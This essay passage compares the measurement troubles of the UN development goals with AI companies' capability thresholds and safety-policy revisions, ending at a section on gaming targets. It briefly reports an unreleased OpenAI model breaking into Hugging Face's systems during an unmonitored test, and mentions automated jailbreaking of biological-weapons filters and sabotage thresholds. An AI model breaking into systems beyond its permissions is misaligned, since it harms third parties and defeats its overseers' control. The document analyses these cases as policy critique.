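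Schooling is similar. The MDG target was for every child to complete primary school, and the main indicators counted children who enrolled and who reached the last grade. A pupil who couldn't read after six years counted the same as one who could. Another indicator measured literacy among people aged 15 to 24, but it reflected the schools of several years earlier. According to the education study in the Power of Numbers project, the goal pushed aside a wider international programme, agreed in 1990, that included the quality of teaching, early childhood, secondary school and adult literacy. The SDGs added an indicator for whether children reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics.

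### Can anyone measure it?

The water indicator measured the wrong thing fairly well. Some of the health targets had the opposite problem. They covered what people cared about, such as malaria and deaths in childbirth, but hardly anyone could measure it. Attaran (2005) argued in *An Immeasurable Crisis?* that the UN could not tell whether things were getting better or worse on several important health targets.

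The malaria target was to halt and begin to reverse the incidence of the disease, meaning the rate of new cases. Nobody knew the rate at the start, and household surveys and clinic records in most affected countries were too crude to establish it later. Two months before the UN based the target mainly on incidence, World Health Organization scientists had written that measuring it would not generally be possible. Seven years into a related campaign to halve malaria deaths, the UN said it was too soon to know whether the burden of malaria had risen or fallen.

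The target for maternal mortality was a cut of three quarters. The best estimate for 2000 was 400 deaths per 100,000 births, but the plausible range was 210 to 620. The true rate could have fallen by nearly two thirds without leaving that range.

Attaran's exception was child mortality, which surveys can measure because parents remember the birth or death of a child. Interviewing about 7,000 women in a country every five years is enough to detect a change of 15 per cent. Such surveys showed that child mortality fell by 30 per cent in Ghana over ten years and rose by 44 per cent in Zimbabwe over eleven.

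McArthur, Sachs and Schmidt-Traub (2005), all members of the UN Millennium Project, which Sachs directed, replied in the same journal with *Response to Amir Attaran*. They agreed that the data on malaria and tuberculosis were poor, but said that Attaran had generalised from the hardest cases. They also separated goals, which are political commitments made by world leaders, from indicators, which statisticians then work out to track those commitments. Without the commitments, they argued, nobody would pay for better statistics, and governments didn't need perfect data on deaths in childbirth to know that emergency obstetric care saves lives.

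Attaran then checked the UN's own audit of all the MDG indicators, including those outside health. To show progress, a country needs one measurement from near the start and another from recent years. *Author's Reply* (Attaran, 2005) reported that for the median indicator, 5 per cent of countries had both measurements, and for 26 indicators, no country did. He didn't accept that money was the obstacle. He estimated from costs in Tanzania that local sites recording births, deaths and illness could cover the world's four billion poorest people for about $40 million a year, less than a thousandth of global aid.

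Attaran was right about the state of the data in 2005, but the later history of the SDGs supports his opponents' claim that goals can produce data. From 2016, the expert group responsible for the SDG indicators graded each one by its method and data. A Tier I indicator has an internationally agreed method, and in every relevant region, at least half of the countries, covering at least half of the population, regularly produce data for it. A Tier II indicator has an agreed method, but too few countries regularly produce the data. A Tier III indicator had no agreed method. When the UN adopted the framework, 83 indicators were in Tier I, 59 in Tier II, 83 in Tier III and five in more than one tier.

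By 2020 agencies and governments had no indicators left in Tier III. IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) now lists 165 indicators in Tier I, 61 in Tier II and eight with parts in different tiers. The global database grew from 330,000 figures in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025. The IAEG-SDGs review of the first decade also reports that for some goals, including gender equality and climate action, fewer than 30 per cent of the indicators have even two data points since 2015, and that several of the complicated indicators still rely on proxies.

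An indicator's tier shows how good its method and data are, but not how well it represents its target. "Improved" water would have scored well. In their reply to Attaran, McArthur and colleagues named access to basic infrastructure among the things the MDGs measured well. The count of people with a borehole was fairly reliable, but it was a poor guide to how many had safe water.

### From a biological-weapons threshold to a test

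To test for Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, evaluators must decide several things its wording leaves open, including who will represent the person with a basic technical background, what that person could have done without the model, and how much extra help is "significant". They also need a harmless substitute task, since they can't let volunteers try to build a weapon.

Question sets such as LAB-Bench are the cheapest method. Evaluators can put hundreds of questions to every new version of a model and compare the scores exactly. A low score is good evidence of safety, as long as the model answers as well as it can, because a model that can't explain a standard laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult one. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model has the knowledge, but a beginner also has to know what to ask, notice when an experiment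 has gone wrong, and do the physical work. Public questions may also be in the training data, so a model may have memorised the answers.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and then judge whether its advice would work. They can follow up a strange answer, try a route that no question-writer thought of, and spot a mistake that would ruin the attempt. But a specialist knows enough to steer the model and ignore its errors, so a beginner might get much less out of it. The result is also the opinion of a few people, which another team may find hard to reproduce, and the company can't safely publish the most revealing details.

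Controlled trials match the wording of the threshold most closely because they measure how much the model helps. Evaluators randomly assign novices to work with either the model or ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare the two groups' results. The task may be to write a plan or to carry out a laboratory procedure with a safe organism. Written plans are cheaper to test, but they leave out the practical work, where many novices would fail.

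The main difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose that 50 novices work with a model and 50 without it, and that ten succeed with it and five without. The success rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, but with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points worse with the model to about 24 points better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, evaluators would need about 200 people in each group. A trial like that takes months, and by the end the company may have released a better model.

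Averages can mislead too. *The Millennium Development Goals Fail Poor Children* (Reidpath, Morel and colleagues, 2009) points out that a country could reach the child mortality target with policies that left poor children worse off, because the national rate doesn't show whose children survive. Similarly, in a novice trial, a model might help a few persistent participants a great deal and the rest not at all. The average benefit would be small, even though the persistent few are the people to worry about.

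AI evaluators therefore face much the same choice as the water statisticians. A question set gives a precise score, but it measures something only loosely related to the danger. A novice trial measures something much closer to the danger, though its estimate is imprecise. A standard question set would probably do well if graded like the SDG indicators. A novice trial would probably do badly because there is no agreed international method for running one, but that would be a poor reason to prefer the question set.

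### When a test becomes too easy

A test saturates when nearly everyone gets top marks and it can no longer separate the good from the very good. The old water indicator had almost saturated in cities by 2015, when 96 per cent of city dwellers had an improved water source. On the stricter measure, urban coverage was 83 per cent in both 2015 and 2024. A city government that looked only at the old figure would have thought the job was nearly finished.

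AI models now score near the maximum on many tests that were hard for them a year or two ago. If one model answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly and its successor answers 97, the difference could easily be chance, even if the successor would be far more useful to a weapon-maker. High scores create a more awkward problem for safety, because question sets were most useful for showing that a model was not dangerous, and they can do this only while models fail them. When a model passes, the company loses the evidence of low risk that was easiest to get, but still has no good evidence that the risk is high.

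The water statisticians dealt with a similar problem by building a ladder of categories. They kept the old categories as the lower rungs, split improved sources by whether fetching water takes more than 30 minutes, and put safely managed water at the top. Old and new figures remained comparable, and countries again had something to improve. AI evaluators can do the same by keeping the old question sets and adding harder questions, longer tasks and trials with people. But they have much less time. The number of countries with estimates of safely managed water took eight years to grow from 96 to 160, and an AI company will replace its models many times in that period.

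### The grey zone

METR and Karnofsky originally assumed that tests would reveal a fairly clear line. They expected a model to cross it early enough for the company to prevent serious harm, and the evidence to be strong enough to win support for government action. Karnofsky now considers this a mistake. A company may lose the ability to show that a risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high, and he calls this gap a "grey zone". Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 and OpenAI's announcement about Astra both fell in this zone.

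Suppose the company in the imaginary trial had decided beforehand that an extra 15 percentage points of success would be significant help. The interval from minus 4 to plus 24 contains both zero and 15, so the trial hasn't shown that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. With evidence this weak, what the company does depends mainly on where its commitment puts the burden of proof. It has to apply safeguards if the commitment requires them unless significant help can be ruled out, but it can carry on without them if significant help must be found first.

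Weak evidence also limits how drastic the response can be. McArthur and colleagues' argument about obstetric care applies to some AI safeguards, because a filter on weapons questions may be worth having even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. Stopping development for months or years is much harder to justify on the same evidence. Karnofsky expects that a company that stopped alone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm, while its rivals used the time to catch up. If he is right, a threshold that requires a company to stop development needs better measurement than one that only requires a filter.

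Companies could shrink the grey zone by running larger trials, which would narrow the interval. Attaran's point about cost applies here too, since a trial with a few hundred volunteers is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. Evaluators could plan the trials before a model is ready so that the results arrive in time to be used. Larger trials would not settle whether a harmless task done by paid volunteers resembles the real one, so some uncertainty will remain however much a company spends.

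### Words or numbers?

The vagueness of many frameworks is a strong reason to use numerical thresholds. A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help also decides what "significant" means, often after it has seen the results and while a product is awaiting release. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, and staff are less able to talk themselves out of acting on it. The SDG statisticians drew a similar lesson from their targets and want future targets to be clear and quantifiable from the start.

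A numerical threshold is only as good as the test behind it. xAI, for example, has tied one of its thresholds to a score on an honesty test. This makes compliance easy to check, but the test may not measure the behaviour that matters. A score that seems demanding today may also be easy for next year's models to reach. The company must then either keep a threshold that every model meets or change the number, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a change is justified or merely convenient for the company.

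The water target shows why it helps to state an aim in words, separately from its indicator. Governments had promised to extend access to "safe drinking water", and statisticians used 88 per cent coverage with improved sources only to track that promise. Critics could therefore argue that the world had reached the number without keeping the promise, and the SDGs could change the indicator while keeping the aim. If governments had promised only the 88 per cent, they would have kept their promise in 2010 and left no grounds for complaint. Similarly, Anthropic's sentence about helping someone with a basic technical background still makes sense after a question set used to test for that ability has become too easy.

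A commitment can be specific without a numerical target. Two researchers in the Power of Numbers project suggest an indicator that sets a deadline for putting a particular legal protection into force. Anyone can check whether the law exists. An AI company could likewise promise that outside biologists will approve the design of a novice trial before the trial begins. The promise would not establish how dangerous the model is, but it would be easy to check whether the company had kept it.

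A commitment can also combine words and numbers, as the SDGs do by keeping the wording of a target fixed while statisticians revise its indicators. An AI company could keep a threshold that describes the danger in words, and then name the tests for each model and the results it would accept as showing that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's reluctance to name the decisive tests in advance is reasonable for a policy meant to last for years, but much harder to defend for a single model a few weeks before testing, when the evaluators already know which tests they plan to run.

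## How high should the bar be set, and who may move it?

Whoever puts a number in a commitment must also decide how demanding to make it. The compilers of the MDGs set the targets for poverty, hunger, water and child mortality as proportional cuts from 1990 levels, such as a half or two thirds. The UN and donors then judged every country against the same cuts, whatever its starting point.

Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2007), in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, compared the pace of progress the goals required with what countries had managed in the past. Many goals required progress about as fast as any country had achieved, or faster. A country could therefore improve extraordinarily fast, partly thanks to aid, and still miss them. Clemens and his co-authors worried that voters in donor countries would conclude that aid didn't work, and that reformers in poor countries would lose support while their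 reforms were succeeding.

Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, argued that the form of the targets made this worse for Africa in particular. Suppose the target is to halve the poverty rate, and the rate falls from 60 to 35 per cent in a poor country and from 10 to 5 per cent in a richer one. The richer country meets the target, while the poorer one misses it with a cut of 42 per cent, even though 25 in every hundred of its people have escaped poverty, against five in the richer country.

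The verdict also depends on whether officials count the people who have something or the people who lack it. In the same example, the share of people who are not poor grew by 63 per cent in the poorer country (from 40 to 65) and by less than 6 per cent in the richer one (from 90 to 95). Easterly pointed out that the water target counted people without a decent source, which made Africa appear to be falling behind even though it was catching up on the share of people with one. For primary schooling, officials instead chose a fixed level of 100 per cent, and African countries had started furthest from it.

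McArthur and Rasmussen's averages for child mortality show how harsh the result could be. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate fell by 1.15 per cent a year in the 1990s and by 3.99 per cent a year after 2000. A country with exactly those figures would have cut child mortality by about 52 per cent between 1990 and 2015. It would still have counted as a failure, despite more than tripling its pace, because the target was a cut of two thirds. To reach that target after such a slow first decade, it would have needed a decline of more than 6 per cent a year from 2000 onwards.

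A demanding target for Africa is still defensible. Child mortality was highest there, and a lower target would have implied that the world was willing to accept more deaths among African children. Easterly's complaint is strongest as a criticism of how people read the results. Reporting each country's pace of progress as well as its distance from the target would have shown both the need and the success.

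Jan Vandemoortele, a UN official who helped to compile the MDGs, replied in *The MDG Conundrum* (2009) that such critics had misread the targets. The compilers had derived them from global trends and meant them for the world as a whole, expecting each government to adapt the numbers to its own starting point. He is right about the origin of the targets, but the UN soon treated them as national ones. A purely global target also gives no particular government anything to do. In the 2015 agreement on the SDGs, governments tried to combine the two levels. Each would set national targets guided by the global ambition but taking account of national circumstances. That is fairer, though it lets a government choose an easy target.

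The target for slums was too easy from the start. Governments promised to significantly improve the lives of at least 100 million slum dwellers by 2020. According to the UN's final report on the MDGs, 792 million people lived in slums in 2000, so the promise covered about one in eight. By 2014 more than 320 million had gained better water, sanitation or housing, over three times the target. Over the same years the number of people living in slums rose to over 880 million, because cities grew faster than conditions improved. Governments could meet the target despite this rise because it was based only on how many people's lives improved, not on how many people lived in slums.

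### How the promise to halve poverty shrank

In *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Pogge compared successive versions of the same promise and accused governments of making the target easier after they had announced it. The last column of the table shows how keeping each version would change the number of people affected, given actual population growth.

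| Promise | Wording | Required fall in the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| World Food Summit, 1996 | Halve the number of undernourished people by 2015 | 50 per cent |
| Millennium Declaration, 2000 | Halve the proportion of the world's people who are extremely poor or hungry by 2015 | about 40 per cent from 2000 |
| MDG list, 2001 | Halve the proportion between 1990 and 2015, counted in practice within developing countries | about 27 per cent from 1990 |

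World population grew by about a fifth between 2000 and 2015, so halving the proportion of people who were poor over that period would reduce their number to about 60 per cent of its 2000 level. The population of developing countries grew by about 46 per cent between 1990 and 2015, so halving the proportion there would reduce the number to about 73 per cent of its 1990 level. The earlier baseline therefore included more population growth, as well as China's progress in the 1990s.

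Each step had respectable reasons behind it. A proportion measures a person's chance of being poor, which is arguably what matters when the population is growing. The UN, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD had already used the 1990 baseline in *A Better World for All*, a joint report published in June 2000, so a deliberate trick is unlikely. But an ordinary reader of the declaration in September 2000 would have assumed that the halving started then. Whatever the officials intended, the changes made the promise easier to keep, and nobody had learned anything new about poverty or found a better way to measure it between the declaration and the list.

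### New ways of counting hunger and poverty

Other revisions are harder to judge because the method of measurement changed too. In 2012 the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which produces the UN's hunger figures, changed how it estimates hunger. It used new data on population, people's heights and food supplies, and allowed for food lost in shops. Under the old method, the number of undernourished people rose from about 850 million in 1990–92 to 925 million in 2010. Under the new one, it fell from about a billion in 1990–92 to 870 million in 2010–12. The revision changed the assessment from failure to near success with three years left before the deadline.

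The FAO had recalculated the old years as well as the new ones, so anyone could see that the new method, rather than a change in hunger itself, had altered the trend. Without that step, a reader would have compared 925 million with 870 million and concluded that 55 million people had escaped hunger in a year or two.

Comparing the FAO's old and revised hunger estimates can't establish which method is better. Critics objected that the FAO's main figure counted only people who got too few calories over a whole year for an inactive life, so it missed hungry labourers and people who went short for a few months after prices rose. The revision also changed the level that countries had to reach, because the target was to halve the proportion of people who were hungry. The estimate for developing countries in 1990–92 rose from about 20 to 23.2 per cent, so the target rose from about 10 to 11.6 per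 cent.

By contrast, the World Bank raised its poverty line in June 2025, from $2.15 a day in 2017 prices to $3.00 in 2021 prices, mainly because poor countries had raised their own national lines. Its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The Bank also applied the new line to earlier years, and now puts the figure for 1990 at about 2.3 billion, so readers can tell that the extra 125 million people had not just become poor. The SDG target allows for such changes because it defines extreme poverty as "currently measured" at $1.25 a day.

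This revision is easy to trust because it made the responsible institutions' record look worse. The direction of a change doesn't by itself prove whether the change is justified, since better data will sometimes favour the people being judged. But anyone whose revision makes a target easier shortly before the deadline should expect to have to show the old and new figures side by side.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

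Statisticians revise the SDG indicators on a published timetable, but an AI company can change its commitments much faster. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

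Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures weren't ready. The first and largest change came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped this commitment. Its table of thresholds lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

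The gap between the two columns is widest for the most capable models. Once AI can dramatically speed up research, the industry as a whole should have security roughly at the level the research institute RAND calls SL4, which is meant to withstand state-backed thieves. Anthropic's own plan for that point is to run research projects on security, monitor its internal work more closely, test its models' behaviour and publish reports.

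Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Loosening the definitions would have resembled the practice Pogge criticized, keeping a promise's name while reducing what it promises, whereas Anthropic lowered its commitment openly and explained why.

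It was still a lower commitment. According to GovAI, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if its competitors had none, while the new policy starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them only if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place did not change.

Later versions made the company's position on pausing a little firmer. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and by July it had added to the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment required it. In November its chief executive announced that the company had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company can therefore delay without having promised to, but outsiders can't predict such delays from the policy.

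### Rewording the AI-research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other. In 2025 Anthropic had two levels for it. A model reached the lower level if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the development of more powerful models. If a model reached the lower level, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company has dealt with them.

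On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that level. It kept a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one.

The timing looks bad, but Anthropic still had some of the work to do. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one, and it did so for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 also added a separate threshold for models that have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. But the company lost an early warning on research ability. It could have kept the lower level beneath the new one, as the water statisticians kept their old categories. Anthropic concedes in its policy that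 earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible.

The remaining threshold was ambiguous. Readers asked whether "two years in one" meant that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two ninefold increases into one year, for 81-fold growth. Researchers who get twice as much done won't necessarily achieve that, because they may still have to wait for computers and experiments.

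By July the definition had grown to several conditions, and Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

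The July version also settled whether AI that only offsets a slowdown counts. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it at its old speed. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because it wants to catch the start of a process that speeds itself up.

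Both clarifications ruled out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach. This made the company's duties less likely to apply, which is a reason for suspicion. But the words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act before the doubling has happened, and automation only has to be a plausible explanation for it. Nor did the new wording make the threshold impossible to meet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought it plausible that models from a week after the July revision had already crossed it, and that in November Anthropic declared it met based on what it expected from future models.

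In May Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, which had covered models that significantly help a team with expert support. It now covers models that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will stop looking for other ways a model could help. The goals page that Anthropic updated in October still used the earlier wording.

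A company can restate old results much as the FAO did, by judging each recent model under both the old and the new wording and publishing the two verdicts together. Anthropic has corrected one past assessment in this way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that its first Risk Report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. It now rates the risk in February 2026 as "low" instead of the "very low" it first reported. Like the World Bank's new poverty line, the correction made the company's record look worse, and readers could see both ratings.

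### The case for achievable goals

Karnofsky defends the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic had set its old requirements by asking what would keep the risk low, without asking whether it could meet them in time. People understood the policy's higher levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought that models with the relevant abilities could well arrive within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection by then without stopping development for a long time, perhaps years. Staff could either pursue long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon, and there was strong pressure to conclude that the models weren't yet capable enough to trigger it.

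He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he runs a faster five-kilometre race when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. A goal should also remain worthwhile if circumstances change. For each item on the new list of goals, Anthropic asked who would have to help, whether those people thought it feasible, and in what situation the company would regret the promise. He argues that very burdensome requirements with small benefits lead staff to obey only the letter of a policy and turn them against safety work in general.

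Clemens, Kenny and Moss had made a similar argument about the MDGs. In both cases, people making real progress face a standard they cannot reach, and everyone is likely to stop taking it seriously. But a development target describes a desirable result, and a country that gets halfway keeps its gains, whereas a safeguard requirement is a condition for going ahead with something dangerous. An engineer sets a bridge's weight limit by what the bridge can carry, even if haulage firms find the limit hard to keep. If the necessary safeguards are out of reach, that may be a reason to wait.

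Anthropic's policy offers a partial answer by putting the company's own plan in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. The recommendations are still based on the danger, so a reader can see how far the company's achievable plan falls short of what it thinks necessary. The policy also requires the company's Risk Reports to discuss whether it meets the higher standard, but doesn't require the company to close the gap.

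The other main objection is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi complains that the version 3 policy abandoned earlier promises, and adds in a follow-up that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He admits that the company gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable.

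That is a fair warning about incentives, since companies that can never relax a promise will make only weak ones. But it doesn't help people who chose an employer or supported a company because of what it had promised. thezvi suggests a more practical standard that still allows rules to change. A company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a model is about to break it, and should sometimes keep a rule it has come to think foolish, even at a real sacrifice. Otherwise, when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold. By this standard, Anthropic had a point in acting early. Karnofsky argues that a change at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other developers.

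He also accepts that a flexible policy leaves a company free to do nothing. The text doesn't require Anthropic's reports or goals to be good. He relies on outsiders to compare what companies publish, which will work only as long as enough people care.

GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first, but partly came round to it because they saw no better option. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because a report that admits a high risk will never attract as much attention as a broken promise or an actual pause. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. But Anthropic's alternatives were to keep its promise and fall behind, or to keep it on paper and invoke its exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the danger. Dropping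 the promise openly seemed better to them than either. They still thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

### What became of the dated goals

The new policy brought capability thresholds closer to the MDGs in one respect, because Anthropic now publishes safety goals with deadlines. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to grade itself on them in public. It says it will try to avoid making goals easier just because it couldn't meet them. Anthropic keeps a dated log of every change on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, including the correction of a mistyped date. *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of the goals it has finished or altered. Seven goals had ended by late October 2026.

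| Goal | First deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 2 April |
| Study how keeping customer data for longer could help catch misuse | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
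| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks automatically, at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Five of the seven were met more or less as written, a far better record than the SDGs', but some of them were small. The first two required only a choice of projects and an internal report, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it was highly confident of meeting them. After the study of customer data, Anthropic was supposed to either set a new goal or announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, because it was already working on the matter and thought its internal processes would keep up the pressure.

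The goal on jailbreaks was more demanding, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. The company pays outside participants who find ways around its filters on biological weapons. It gave its automated system the same eight questions to try against three generations of the filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the test itself, but it had described the test eight months earlier, so it had little room to choose a flattering one afterwards.

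The goal for Claude's constitution, the published document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new text, whether inside or outside the company. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the 90 days can now start later.

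The same goal included regular checks on a sample of the training data. Anthropic ran them, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped. It also tested its methods for detecting misbehaviour less extensively than it had intended. Eighteen days after the deadline, it retired the goal. Stopping the checks was sensible, and Anthropic openly acknowledged the shortfall in testing in its log. But the archive lists the goal as "retired", so readers have to go through the details to learn that the company did not do everything it had promised by the deadline.

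The postponed goal shows how hard it is to apply Anthropic's own rule about revisions. The company said it had moved people to broader security improvements because these would do more good. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks, a central part of the project, were feasible within a year or two. Outsiders can't tell how much the postponement reflected a choice of priorities and how much the work had proved too difficult. The finished project included prototypes and a list of the measures needed, but Anthropic had put little effort into the physical security mentioned in the original description.

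Anthropic's harder deadlines are still to come. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats, and a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help. A broad set of security improvements is due by July 2027. When it wrote the goals, the company expected to achieve most of them by the time AI could automate its research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. Because the goals have dates and the capability threshold does not, AI could reach the threshold before the safeguards are due.

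### When competitors don't keep up

Anthropic's old policy always contained an exception for the behaviour of competitors. According to GovAI, in 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, it could consider loosening them if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also have pressed the American government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and few readers noticed it.

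Version 3.0 reversed this by listing situations in which competitors' behaviour would make Anthropic do more. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

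The promises to delay apply only when Anthropic knows a good deal about other companies' unreleased models and security, which those companies mostly keep secret. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack this information. If several developers were close together and at least one were careless, neither promise would apply, even though people would most want a company to slow down in that situation.

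OpenAI's April 2025 framework still allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may also depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

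No development target has such a clause, and it would make little sense there, because a child in Ghana needs the same protection whether or not Nigeria meets its target. The clause makes some sense for AI, because filters on one model prevent less harm if a weapon-maker can already get the same help from an unfiltered one. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company, since a model that sabotages its own developer's research does the same damage whatever safeguards other developers have. And if each company may drop to slightly above the level of the least careful one, a single careless release could lower the standard everywhere. OpenAI's requirement to announce the change would at least make the decline visible.

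OpenAI's most recent revision came from its own failures. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the rewrite to early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities and an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model at the time because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

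OpenAI tightened its practice before it had put new commitments in writing. It now requires continuous monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above the level of an earlier model, Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

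OpenAI had to classify Astra in the middle of this rewrite. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied the existing threshold and placed the model at the "Critical" level, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. The company could have waited for the new framework and judged Astra by more convenient rules. Its decision comes close to what thezvi asks for, since it settled the pending case under the old rule even though it already thought that rule out of date.

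Four weeks later the replacement was still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify this. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, it can relax its new practices without amending any rule.

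## How are targets and thresholds gamed?

A government or company that finds a commitment hard to keep can also leave the wording unchanged and game the reported result, which means improving that result without improving what it was meant to measure. Some gaming is fraud, but much of it consists of permitted choices about what to count, often made by people who believe in the aim.

Two social scientists gave their names to laws about this. The economist Charles Goodhart drew his from the British government's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Donald Campbell, a founder of the field that evaluates social programmes, argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social statistic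 to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples, which *Campbell's Law* recounts, is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers can raise it by not recording a complaint until they have solved the case, or by pressing a suspect to confess to crimes that someone else committed.

Goodhart's law is a warning that a statistic may stop being informative. The harm in Campbell's police example is worse, because the police also record real crimes as solved while the culprits go free.

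### Soviet factories and English hospitals

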